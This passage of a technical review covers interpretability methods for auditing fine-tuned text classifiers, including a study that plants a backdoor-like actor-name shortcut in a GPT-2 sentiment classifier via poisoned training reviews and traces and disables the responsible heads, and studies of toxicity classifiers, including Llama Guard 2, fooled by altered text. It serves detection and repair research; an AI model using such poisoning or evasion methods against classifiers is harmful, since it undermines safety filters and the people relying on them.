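Poor estimates can still produce good circuits because only the important edges need to rank near the top. In GPT-2 small, only six edges outside the manual two-name circuit scored above 0.25 in magnitude. The manual circuits are also imperfect, so matching them is a lenient test. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain, which improved the results on the Python task. This is a sensible default for a small classifier, although ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP has wrongly discarded.

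EAP fails when the measure is KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, for the unpatched network, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero. Using the margin instead avoids this, but a saturated unit like the one in the tanh example can still make EAP miss an effect.

### EAP with integrated gradients

EAP-IG deals with vanishing gradients by measuring them at several points between the two inputs. If x is the original input as a list of token embeddings, x′ the counterfactual, and s the number of steps, then the score of an edge is

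(u′ − u) · (1/s) Σₖ ∇ᵥm(x′ + (k/s)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to s.

In the tanh example, suppose z moves evenly from 0 to 3 as the input changes. Averaging the gradient at five points gives an estimate of 1.39, and averaging it at fifty points gives 1.93, much closer to the true value of 1.99. In a real network, the activations don't move evenly as the embeddings are blended, so more steps may not bring the estimate this close to the exact effect. The blended embeddings also don't correspond to any text, and the network may respond to them in unusual ways.

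Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used five steps on GPT-Neo-125m (about the size of GPT-2 small) to study how it recites passages from its training data. They searched for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that retained at least 85 percent of the behaviour, and found circuits with at most 5 percent of the model's edges.

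EAP-IG with five steps should take about four times as much computation as plain EAP, but the measured difference can be smaller. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares search methods on partly synthetic transformers whose true circuits are known. On an A100, EAP took an average of 33.7 seconds per case and EAP-IG took 49.1, perhaps because fixed overheads make up much of the time on small networks. The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, took 16.3 seconds. Turning EAP's circuit into the true one would require an average of 3.61 edge changes, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.16 for CircuitLasso. These differences in accuracy are modest, and networks with planted circuits may be easier to analyse than a classifier that learned its rule from data.

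### Relevance patching and other corrections

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but uses layer-wise relevance propagation in place of the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output's score among the components of each layer so that the total stays the same from one layer to the next. RelP needs only one backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as plain attribution patching.

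The tanh example shows why this can help. A simple rule that preserves the total passes the unit's whole contribution back to its input, which means replacing the gradient with 2 tanh(z)/z. At z = 3, this is 0.66, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the true effect of 1.99. But the estimate is exact only because the neutral value of z is zero. If the neutral name gave z = 1, the true effect would be 0.47 and the estimate would be 1.33, which has the right sign but is nearly three times too large.

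Other corrections target particular sources of error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) lists one that corrects how gradients flow through attention weights and normalisation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the gradient changes. But a second-order term doesn't always fix the estimate for a saturated unit. In the tanh example, it raises the estimate at z = 3 only from 0.06 to 0.24, because the curve is nearly flat there and the steep part is too far away.

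*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* tests whether researchers can patch a few components exactly, measure the errors in the estimates for those components, and use those errors to adjust the other estimates. The test includes the extra runs and the fitting in the method's total compute, which makes the evaluation fair.

Even perfect estimates of the effect of replacing each component alone would not guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit test replaces many components together. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that do little until researchers remove the heads that copy the correct name, so a circuit selected from accurate estimates can still omit the backup heads.

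### Pruning heads before path patching

Accelerated Path Patching (APP), the method from Andersen and colleagues' 2025 paper, keeps the exact measurements and reduces the number of heads to test. It borrows from pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. The inputs are the same matched pairs that path patching uses, and there are four steps:

1. Score the heads with FLAP, an existing pruning method that uses their weights and activations, and remove those with low scores.
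2. Separately, score them with a contrastive version of FLAP, which multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between the activations on the two inputs.
3. Merge the two sets of surviving heads.
4. Run automated path patching on the merged set.

The contrastive score finds heads that react to the difference between the inputs, such as the planted name. It misses heads that behave the same on both inputs but are necessary for the task, so ordinary FLAP is still needed. To decide how many heads to remove, Andersen and colleagues look for where performance suddenly drops and stop just before it.

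Tests of APP covered five tasks and four models with up to 7 billion parameters. On average, pruning removed 56 percent of the heads from the search. APP required 60 to 93 percent less computation than path patching on the full model. The savings exceed 56 percent partly because path patching repeats its search for each important head, and pruning leaves fewer heads to test each time.

APP was faster than path patching, but its circuits recovered less of the original margin, averaging 70 percent compared with 76 percent. On the two-name task in GPT-2 large, path patching kept 193 heads and recovered 93 percent, while APP kept 92 heads and recovered 68 percent. On a task about gendered pronouns, however, APP found only a third of the 73 heads that path patching had found in the same model, and its circuit of 23 heads performed better.

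The experiments covered only attention heads, so this version would miss the early MLP blocks in the film-review classifier. Andersen and colleagues note that FLAP can also handle MLP blocks, but they did not test this.

### A task on which the estimates failed

Gradient estimates sometimes don't produce a usable circuit. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close the brackets in short lines of code such as "print(str(str(454". Each model had a single token for each number of closing brackets from one to four, so the task was effectively a choice among four labels.

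Rai and colleagues report that in preliminary tests, edge attribution patching and similar approximations did not yield reasonably faithful circuits. They used exact patching instead, and limited the computation by testing only the attention heads and keeping all the MLP layers in the circuit. They give no figures for the failed attempts, so it isn't clear how far the estimates fell short or whether other settings would have worked. Their result is still a good reason to check any estimated circuit with exact patching before interpreting it, especially when the classifier answers with label tokens.

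Their study also suggests that some audits don't need a full circuit. They ranked the heads, without patching, by how reliably each one's direct contribution favoured the correct token. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy on four brackets was zero, and amplifying the outputs of the ten top-ranked heads raised it to about 100 percent. Amplifying ten such heads in GPT-2 Medium had a similar effect, but adding five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions reduced accuracy to 4 percent. The earlier heads matter to the computation, but amplifying them disrupts it. An auditor who wants to correct a classifier may therefore do better to rank the late heads this way than to find a complete circuit, although the ranking won't show where those heads get their information.

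### Work that computing does not remove

Even with faster searches, someone still has to choose the behaviour, prepare the inputs and decide how finely to divide the network. Conmy and colleagues say that ACDC automates only the patching after these decisions.

For open-ended behaviour, preparing the inputs can be most of the project. Lasy and colleagues searched about 16 million Wikipedia passages and found 4,047 that the model could continue perfectly from memory. They shortened each opening until the model stopped reciting, which showed the exact token where it switched from memory to new text. For one experiment, they then looked for a similar passage that the model had not memorised but that led it to predict the same next token. This method avoids writing counterfactuals by hand, so it could help with toxicity, where minimal pairs are hard to write. But the matches are loose. One pair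 compares a South Korean fencer with a South Korean sprinter, so the name and the sport differ as well as the memorisation.

Someone also has to work out what each component does, which gets harder as models grow because their circuits tend to grow too. With automated path patching, Andersen and colleagues found 21 heads for the two-name task in GPT-2 small, 193 in GPT-2 large and 121 in Qwen2.5-7B, but they didn't try to interpret them. Wang and colleagues had to design separate experiments for each group of heads in their 26-head circuit. Interpreting a circuit of 193 heads would take much more work, even if the search took no compute.

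*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. This is close to what a classifier with label tokens does. Direct logit attribution and activation patching worked at that size and identified a small set of important heads and MLP blocks. Explaining the heads was harder, because some of those that select the correct letter seemed to track an answer's position in the list, but this explanation held only partly when the labels were random letters.

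Later searches have mostly improved the methods rather than moved to larger models. The largest models searched by Andersen and colleagues and by Rai and colleagues had about 7 billion parameters, a tenth of Chinchilla's size. Work on larger models has moved towards features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025), for example, traced feature circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. So there is evidence that researchers can locate important components in a large model, but much less evidence that they can explain a complete circuit of those components.

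### What a feature dictionary costs by comparison

No published comparison seems to measure the compute used by circuit search and dictionary training on the same classifier, but a rough estimate is possible. For a classifier the size of GPT-2 small and reviews of 200 tokens, exact patching of all 156 components on 200 reviews processes about 6.2 million tokens. That equals the number of tokens in 31,200 reviews, which is a reasonable training set for a dictionary specific to this classifier.

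Running the classifier takes about 170 million arithmetic operations per token. Training an SAE as large as Kerrigan and colleagues' adds about 57 million, or six for each of its 9.4 million weights. Training a dictionary for one layer therefore takes about a third more computation than patching every component once, and training dictionaries for all 12 layers takes about five times as much as the patching. Exact patching of every edge takes far more computation than training dictionaries or patching components, and attribution patching takes far less.

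The dictionary, however, only has to be trained once. An auditor can use it to investigate any number of suspicions, whereas each new counterfactual requires a new search. This hardly matters if the auditor can use attribution patching, since 50 searches with 200 pairs each would take only slightly more computation than patching every component once. Anyone who falls back on circuit analysis has also already trained the dictionary, so the extra computation matters little at this size, and the auditor's time is probably the larger expense.

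Training a dictionary takes more compute when the model is larger or the dictionary is more ambitious. Tillman and Mossing trained their GPT-4o dictionary on more than 140 billion tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 but considered them computationally prohibitive for OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

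The transcoders' size helps to explain this. Each feature needs separate output weights for its own layer and every later one. Draye and colleagues used 32 features for every number in GPT-2's vectors, which gives the transcoders about 1.7 billion weights, nearly 14 times as many as the model itself. The same design would have about 300 billion weights for a typical 7-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary SAE at one or two layers is much smaller, so some dictionaries are still feasible at this scale.

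### Retraining the network to have smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues tried to reduce the work by changing the model instead of the search. An attention head normally gives some weight to every earlier token, even if most of the weights are tiny. They added a switch to each of these token-to-token connections and continued training, with a penalty for every open switch. If Aₗ is the set of open connections in layer l, the training minimises

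Σₗ E|Aₗ|, subject to loss ≤ τ,

where the loss measures how well the model predicts text and τ is a limit slightly above its original loss. For GPT-2, the limit was 3.50 and the original loss 3.48. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 2.29 and 2.25. The retrained models kept less than half a percent of the connections and did about as well as before at predicting text.

On tasks such as copying a sequence and choosing between two names, the circuits that explained 90 percent of the model's preference for the correct answer had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections after retraining. For one copying prompt, GPT-2's circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9. Calculating which heads connect the transcoder features on a prompt took minutes instead of hours.

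The main objection is that the resulting circuit explains a changed model. Draye and colleagues say the retraining lets the model reorganise its connectivity, so the original may have reached the same answers in a different way. They trained the sparse models to match the original's output probabilities, but two networks can produce matching outputs on almost all text through different mechanisms.

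For an audit, the objection is more serious than the small rise in loss suggests. Suppose someone applied this method to the film-review classifier with the same allowance of 0.02, and the planted name appeared in 1 percent of the reviews. If removing the shortcut raised the loss on those reviews by 1, the average loss would rise by only 0.01, which is within the allowance. The penalty on open connections would then favour cutting the route from the name to the verdict, and the sparse classifier could lack the fault the auditor was looking for.

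If the developer deploys the sparse classifier in place of the original, the explanation applies to the model in use. Otherwise, the auditor should run both versions on the matched reviews and check that the name moves the margin by about the same amount in each. Even if it does, the heads in the sparse circuit are only candidates, and the auditor still has to test them by patching them in the original classifier.

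## Circuits found in fine-tuned text classifiers

Few researchers have traced a fine-tuned text classifier's decisions component by component. The film-review classifier is the most complete case, because the same team planted the fault, located the attention heads responsible and disabled them. Studies of toxicity, phishing, insecure code and sentiment each include some of these steps, but in some of them the only evidence for claims about attention heads is pictures of where those heads attend.

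### Planting a misleading name

Eshuijs and colleagues took a public collection of IMDB film reviews and used name-recognition software to replace each actor's name with a placeholder. They cut every review to two sentences, keeping those around an actor's name if there was one. For each classifier, they arbitrarily picked a "good" actor to place in positive training reviews and a "bad" actor to place in negative ones.

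The training set had 24,862 reviews. In the main experiments, the planted names appeared in 72 of them, or about 0.3 percent. (The paper gives 0.03 percent in one place, which doesn't match its count.) The test set had about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions, with the original actor, the good actor and the bad actor. The table shows accuracy averaged over four trained classifiers.

| True sentiment | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
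|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 33% | 70% | 87% |

With the good actor's name in a negative review, the classifier was wrong two times out of three. Averaged over the two misleading combinations, the names lowered accuracy by

((84.09 − 54.30) + (69.91 − 33.43)) / 2 = 33.1 points.

Yet the classifier was right on 77 percent of reviews with their original names, and a developer could not detect the problem with the names from that figure.

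The loss in accuracy grew with how often the names appeared in training. When they appeared in 0.1 percent of reviews, accuracy fell by 11 points. At 1 percent it fell by 72 points, which means the classifier got nearly every misleading review wrong. The names did not have to be perfect predictors, since accuracy still fell by 19 points when one review in ten paired a planted name with the opposite label.

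### From the verdict back to the name

Eshuijs and colleagues ran path patching on 200 positive reviews containing the bad actor's name. In the first round, which measures direct effects on the label scores, head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2, counting layers from zero) had the largest effect, and heads 10.10 and 10.6 had smaller ones. The researchers call these three the label heads. No MLP block had a significant direct effect.

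Head 11.2 in the fine-tuned classifier attended more to the planted actor's name than to random names, and its output also moved the margin further towards a label when the name was the planted one.

In the second round of patching, the first MLP block had the largest effect through the label heads' values, and many later blocks acted similarly. Patching through the keys also showed an effect from one attention head in the first layer, but it was much smaller than the first MLP block's.

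In the resulting account, MLP blocks first add information about the actor to the residual stream at the position of the actor's name. The label heads at the last token then read this information and push the prediction towards "negative".

GPT-2 lets each token attend only to earlier tokens, so the vector at the name contains no information about the words that follow. If a review names the actor and then says that the writer fell asleep, the label heads can collect evidence from the name that doesn't reflect the second half of the sentence. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as deciding before processing the complete input. "Before" refers to position in the text, since the label heads are in the last two layers, where the classifier has had plenty of opportunity to process the rest of the review. The label heads add the name's contribution to the evidence from the other components.

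The first MLP block's contribution is less certain. The researchers suggest that it retrieves facts associated with the actor, but they take this idea from earlier work on how MLP blocks store knowledge. Their patching shows that the label heads depend on the block's output, but not what that output represents.

They also repeated the search with other names, other training frequencies and the good actor in negative reviews. In these nine searches, the three strongest heads were always in layers 9 to 11, but no head was in the top three more than four times. An auditor can therefore expect to find such heads near the end of GPT-2, but can't reuse one classifier's list of heads for another.

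Rare shortcuts were harder to trace. The effect ran through a few components when the names appeared often in training, but was spread across more components when they appeared rarely. The researchers think that a classifier with many examples of a shortcut develops components specific to it. At the lowest frequencies, the top head hardly distinguished the planted name from a random one, as expected when the name lowers accuracy by only a point or two.

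### How much of the effect the circuit carries

To test the circuit, the researchers ran the classifier on reviews with a random name and inserted the bad actor's activations only along the path from the first MLP block to the label heads and then to the output. All other activations kept their values for the random name.

In positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1 percent with the random name and 63.5 percent with the bad actor's name. Patching the circuit lowered accuracy from 83.1 to 72.1 percent, which the researchers calculated as 57 percent of the full drop. In negative reviews, where the bad actor's name makes the right answer more likely, accuracy rose from 72.2 percent with the random name to 88.8 percent with the bad actor's name. Patching the circuit raised it to 83.6 percent, or 69 percent of the full rise.

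A circuit of one MLP block and a few heads reproduces more than half of the shortcut. Some of the rest probably runs through the later MLP blocks, which showed an effect in the second round but were not in the tested circuit.

These percentages count the reviews whose label changes, not how far the margin moves. Suppose the bad actor's name lowers the margin by 2 and the circuit alone lowers it by 1.4. The circuit then accounts for 70 percent of the effect on every review. But if most positive reviews start with a margin between 1.4 and 2, the full effect flips them and the circuit alone doesn't, so the circuit seems to explain very little. If most start near zero, the circuit alone flips them too and seems to explain almost everything. Comparing margins would have measured the circuit's strength regardless of where the reviews start.

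### Disabling the label heads

The patching test shows that the circuit can produce the mistake. Ablation tests whether the classifier needs these heads to make the mistake, and might also fix it. The table shows accuracy after ablation, with the change in brackets.

| True sentiment | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.4% (−8.3) | 82.2% (−0.3) | 81.4% (+18.5) |
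| Negative | 61.8% (+30.2) | 73.1% (+0.6) | 74.8% (−13.9) |

The average drop in accuracy caused by misleading names fell from about 30 points to 6, while accuracy on the original names changed by less than a point. The classifier also became less accurate on reviews where the name agreed with the true label. A successful repair should have this effect, because the classifier had been relying on the name to get those reviews right.

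Removing the attention heads did almost no harm to the model's other behavior on these short reviews. This is encouraging for component analysis in general, because attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so some harm would be expected.

Recovery differed between the classes. Positive reviews with the bad actor's name recovered to within a point of those with original names. Negative reviews with the good actor's name reached only 61.8 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for those with original names. One possible reason is that the main search used only the bad actor in positive reviews, and the good actor's name may act partly through other heads. Head 11.1, which was not one of the original label heads, was among the top three in the search that used the good actor. The researchers also point out that other heads may have compensated for the missing ones.

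### Dividing a head's output among the tokens

The label heads also gave Eshuijs and colleagues a way to score the words of a review, which they call Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It relies on the fact that a head's output is a sum with one term per token, αⱼWxⱼ, which is the attention on token j times the content the head copies from it. Projecting this onto the difference between the two class vectors gives the token's share of the margin, and the method adds up the shares from the selected heads:

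HTA(j) = Σ αⱼ (Wxⱼ) · (w_A − w_B).

The sum runs over a set H of heads, each with its own α, W and x. A head belongs to H if the size of its direct contribution to the margin exceeds a threshold. Ignoring normalisation and constants, a head's scores summed over all tokens equal its direct logit attribution.

An invented example shows why both factors are necessary. A head gives 50 percent of its attention to the actor's surname and 30 percent to a comma. The content it copies from the surname is worth 2.0 towards "negative", and the content from the comma is worth 0.1. Multiplying the two factors gives scores of 1.0 for the surname and 0.03 for the comma. The head's attention alone would make the comma look more than half as important as the surname.

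The researchers compared HTA with two established methods of input attribution, which score the words of an input without tracing the components that use them. LIME runs the classifier on many copies of the text with words removed and fits a simple model to the results. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient of the output along a path from an uninformative baseline to the real input. The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 positive reviews per classifier, once with the bad actor's name and once with a random name, and measured how well the scores on the names separated the two cases.

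HTA and LIME had similar AUCs, both higher than that of integrated gradients. HTA had a higher Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. A large Cohen's d makes it easier to choose a cut-off when few labelled examples are available. HTA also needs only one run of the classifier per review, whereas LIME needs at least a thousand.

This was a fairly easy test because the researchers knew that the shortcut was a name and looked only at the scores on names. An auditor who didn't know this would have to notice the actor's name among all the other high-scoring words, and the experiment doesn't test that.

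Across the five top-scoring words from each ordinary review, HTA and LIME each picked 29 strongly emotional words in total, while integrated gradients picked 16. HTA also found an unplanted shortcut, the rating "4/10" in a negative review, which the other two methods scored as hardly important. HTA gave the high score to the "10" because the rating is only meaningful once both numbers have appeared.

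The same behaviour could mislead a reader when the classifier is working properly. If GPT-2 gathers the meaning of a whole sentence at the full stop, HTA will give the full stop a high score. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest decomposing the vectors at such tokens further. They tested only actors' names in decoder models, so it is unclear whether models process other shortcuts in a similar way.

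### Toxicity classifiers that fail on altered text

Small changes to a comment can make a toxicity classifier fail on almost every example. To find out which attention heads are responsible, researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. They then set each head's output to zero in turn, first on ordinary texts and then on texts altered to fool the classifier. They call this activation patching, but by the definitions used here it is zero ablation.

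In their first results, from September 2025, they distinguished two kinds of head. Ablating head 0.4 lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 24 percent. Heads 0.2 and 1.3 mattered little on ordinary text, but suppressing them raised accuracy on altered text by 8 to 9 percent.

In larger experiments, other heads had much larger effects, 9.5 in BERT and 6.1 in RoBERTa. Ablating head 6.1 alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments from almost zero to about 70 percent and lowered its accuracy on ordinary comments by at most 0.6 points. Ablating heads chosen on half of the altered texts worked equally well on the other half.

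The small downside is misleading, however, because only 7.9 percent of ordinary Jigsaw comments are toxic. The researchers also measured the downside and benefit of ablating RoBERTa's top two heads on test sets with different proportions of toxic text.

| Share of toxic comments | Accuracy lost on ordinary text | Accuracy gained on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 points | 87.1 points |
| 50% | 19.5 points | 48.6 points |
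| 90% | 36.9 points | 9.9 points |

From the first and last rows, we can calculate that the ablation corrected about 97 percent of the altered harmless comments and almost none of the altered toxic ones. It also lowered the detection rate for ordinary toxic comments by about 41 percentage points. These two heads evidently carry much of the classifier's evidence for toxicity, as the researchers also concluded, and ablating them makes it less likely to label any comment toxic. This reduces false alarms but would be a poor defence for a moderator worried about missing toxic comments.

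The result was different on ToxiGen, where ablating RoBERTa's top two heads raised accuracy on altered text by 27 to 38 points and lowered it on ordinary text by at most 2.4 points. No single head dominated to the same degree, so ablation recovered less in total, but the recovery looks more like a real repair because accuracy rose in both classes.

The researchers also examined Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Ablating head 1.29 raised its accuracy on altered ToxiGen texts from 3.3 to 40.6 percent. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed, so the ablation is unlikely to have simply made the verdicts more random, which would also have moved accuracy on the altered texts toward 50 percent. None of the ten heads that mattered most on ordinary texts were among the ten that mattered most on altered texts.

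The benefit of ablation varied between demographic groups. On ToxiGen, ablating the most sensitive head for each group raised accuracy on altered texts by 51 percent for texts about women but only 30 percent for texts about Muslims. Most heads in layer 9 were sensitive only for texts about Asian and Mexican people, and on Jigsaw, head 10.7 was sensitive only for comments about bisexual people. If these differences are real, a repair chosen for its average effect could protect some groups much less than others. Some of the variation may be chance, though, because the best of 144 heads will appear effective for any group, especially one with few examples.

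The researchers ranked heads by ablating them one at a time, even when they then suppressed several together. These ablations don't show where head 6.1 gets its information or which later components use it.

### Phishing: heads identified by their attention

Attention maps are much easier to produce than interventions, because one ordinary run of the network gives the attention weights of every head. Kalnare (2025), in *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks*, distinguishes observing attention weights, which can suggest what a head responds to, from patching, an intervention that can show whether the head affects the prediction. The formula for HTA shows why the two can differ, since a head may attend strongly to a word and copy nothing from it that moves the margin.

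The studies of text classifiers differ in this respect, and also in whether anyone had trained the model for the task.

| Task | Fine-tuned? | Evidence about attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Yes | Path patching and ablation |
| Toxicity | Yes | Ablation of heads, singly and in small groups |
| Phishing | Yes | Attention maps only |
| Insecure code | No | Attention statistics, with an ablation result for one of the five top heads |
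| Sentiment in GPT-2 | No, only a probe | None, because the patching covered whole layers |

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with 8 to 12 billion parameters to detect phishing by answering "SPAM" or "LEGIT". They trained only small additions to the query and value matrices of the attention heads. Gemma 2 9B did best when trained on three collections of emails together, with an F1 score of 0.91 on held-out emails from the same collections.

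To explain Gemma's remaining mistakes, the researchers used SHAP, which scores each word by its average effect on the prediction over many combinations of the other words. In one case, Gemma classified a commercial newsletter about computer security as legitimate. "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the prediction towards "LEGIT" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers conclude that the model had learned to associate a formal, professional style with legitimate email, probably from the corporate emails in its training data.

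To study the attention heads, the researchers then compared a legitimate email with versions that contained one suspicious element, such as a generic greeting, and looked for heads whose attention changed. A head in layer 6 linked the demand for action in the subject line to "Dear Valued Customer", so they called it a greeting detector. They also labeled a head in layer 5 a threat detector and one in layer 2 a suspicious-link detector.

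Bobe and colleagues report no ablation or patching of any of these heads, so their evidence for the link detector does not show the "direct causal link" they claim between the head and the feature. In the heatmap, the parts of a numerical web address form a bright line along the diagonal, and the word "here" attends to the start of the address. A head that always attends to the current or previous token would produce a similar line for any text. They also show no heatmaps from before fine-tuning, so their claim that fine-tuning reshaped these heads into detectors lacks support.

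Even if the labels are right, these heads don't explain the mistake that prompted the investigation. They respond to greetings, threats and links, whereas the newsletter got through because of its professional style.

### Insecure code: a theory that its own ablations contradict

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B, without fine-tuning, classifies C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. They used 236 functions with security flaws and 236 without. They concluded that the model relies on attention heads that detect safe coding patterns, and labels a function vulnerable when those heads are inactive.

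This conclusion comes from a score that compares each head's attention on the two kinds of code:

I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 (H_safe − H_vulnerable).

Here m is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and H is the average entropy, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The five scores largest in magnitude were all negative, and head 5.2 had the largest of these at −0.49.

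Differences in length could produce the same pattern. Attention over a longer text tends to have a lower peak and a higher entropy, so if the vulnerable functions were longer on average, many heads would score below zero whatever they detected. There is some reason to suspect they were longer, because the researchers counted far more active units for vulnerable code, up to about 220,000 in a layer. That is too many for a single token in a model of this size, so the counts presumably add up over all the tokens and would be higher for longer functions.

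The study also includes interventions, on functions that the model had originally judged correctly.

| Ablated part | Vulnerable functions still caught | Safe functions still cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All of layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| All of layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 0.2 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Head 0.2 is the only one of the five supposed safety detectors with an ablation result, and that result is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. If the model flags code because its safety detectors are inactive, ablating one should make it flag more safe functions while still flagging the vulnerable ones. With head 0.2 ablated, the model instead missed nearly 40 percent of the vulnerable functions and still classified almost all of the safe ones as safe. Al Atiiq and colleagues report no ablation results for heads 5.2 and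 7.6, which are central to their account.

The neuron result is better evidence. The researchers chose the 20 neurons whose activation was highest on vulnerable code relative to safe code. Removing them halved detection of vulnerable code and had little effect on accuracy for safe functions. A comparison with 20 random neurons would have strengthened the evidence. The ablations suggest that Gemma classifies code as vulnerable only when it detects positive evidence of a flaw, and otherwise outputs "safe".

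### Sentiment in GPT-2 without fine-tuning

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) used the same model as the film-review study, on nearly the same task, but did not fine-tune it. The classifier was a linear probe on the final layer, which classified sentiment with 95 percent accuracy on held-out data. Hatua swapped activations between paired sentences, such as one with "wonderful" and one with "horrible", one layer at a time, to see how far the probe's answer changed.

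Swapping activations at a sentiment word's position had the largest effect in the first four layers. In those layers, a given word's effect also varied little between sentences, with a variability of 0.038 compared with 0.356 in later layers. This supports the idea that early layers register whether a word is positive or negative before its context matters. It also fits the film-review circuit, where information about the actor enters through MLP blocks at the actor's name.

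Hatua used 8,000 pairs that varied properties such as negation, sarcasm and intensifiers. The last four layers accounted for 46 percent of the total effect, the middle four for 39 percent and the first four for 15 percent, although the middle layers had been expected to handle these properties.

This may be weaker evidence about where GPT-2 processes context than it seems. The paper doesn't make clear whether the swapped activation is the residual stream. If it is, its value at a late layer includes everything the earlier layers contributed, so the effect of a swap can grow with depth even when the last layers do little themselves. Patching individual heads and MLP blocks would show whether the last layers process context or mostly carry forward what earlier layers computed, and Hatua recommends it as the next step.

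The detailed results are also hard to reconcile. Supposedly, seven of the 15 kinds of context had their largest effect in the first three layers, but layers 9, 10 and 11 were the three most important for 13 of the 15. Both statements can't be true of the same measurements, because the layer with the largest effect must be among the top three. Only the general finding that early layers represent word sentiment and later layers account for context seems safe to apply to other work. Even that finding comes from using a probe to read GPT-2, which had no output layer trained to make the decision.

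### What the circuits added to input attribution

Discovering that the actor's name mattered did not require a circuit. LIME separated planted names from random ones about as well as HTA did by AUC. Kalnare's only criticism of such methods is that they identify important inputs without showing how the network uses them. A developer who knows only that the name matters can clean the training data and retrain. In the film-review study, knowing how the network used the name let Eshuijs and colleagues remove most of the fault by disabling a few heads in the existing classifier.

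The circuit also explained why a clearly negative phrase later in the review may fail to correct the name's influence. The vector that the label heads read at the name cannot include that phrase. Word-by-word scores would be stronger for the name than for the phrase whether the classifier weighed the two against each other or never combined them.

Circuit analysis distinguished two kinds of failure in the toxicity classifiers. In RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the altered comments caused errors through heads that the classifier also needs to recognise toxicity, so suppressing those heads seriously harms its performance. In Llama Guard 2 on ToxiGen, the heads that caused the errors were separate from the ones the classifier normally relies on. Word scores could identify the words responsible in both cases, but they could not show that only Llama Guard 2 has heads that can be suppressed with little loss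 of performance.

The phishing study is the exception, because SHAP supplied the whole diagnosis and the attention maps revealed only detectors for unrelated features. Its researchers already had what they needed to run a more useful experiment. They could have rewritten the newsletter in an informal style, keeping the content and length the same, and patched each head's output from one version into the other. Heads whose patching changed the margin would have been candidates for the source of the mistaken reliance on professional language, and ablating them on other newsletters would have tested the diagnosis.

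## Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model

Eshuijs and colleagues found that head 11.2 in the film-review classifier attends more to the planted actor's name than to other names. The same head in GPT-2, the base model, may already have attended to names before fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning only had to train the classifier to associate this name with a label. If not, it also had to train the head to attend to names. Studying the classifier alone can't show which happened.

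Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, apart from any new output layer. Each attention head and MLP block in the classifier therefore has a counterpart in the base model, and started fine-tuning with that counterpart's weights. This lets researchers compare the two models part by part, or move a part's output from one model into the other.

### Patching from one model into the other

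Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two inputs, while the cross-model version uses two models and one input:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on an input and store the outputs of the chosen components.
2. Run the base model on the same input and record its answer.
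3. Run the base model again, replacing the outputs of the same components with the stored ones. Everything after them updates as usual.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the patched base model's accuracy with the accuracy of each unpatched model.

If the fine-tuned model is better at the task, the result can be written as

share of the gap closed = (patched base − base) / (fine-tuned − base).

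A large share means that the stored outputs contain much of what makes the fine-tuned model better, and that the later layers of the base model can use it without further training. Those layers would not necessarily be able to use it, because fine-tuning could have changed how the network represents the information.

Even if the share is large, the patched components themselves may not have improved. As with denoising, a late head may only be passing on an improvement made earlier in the network. If patching fails, the components may be irrelevant, or the base model may be unable to use their new outputs.

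### Entity tracking: the same heads after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues studied a task in which Llama-7B reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic. Goat was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, while FLoat's training changed all the weights.

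The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. They then kept the same heads in each of the other models and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

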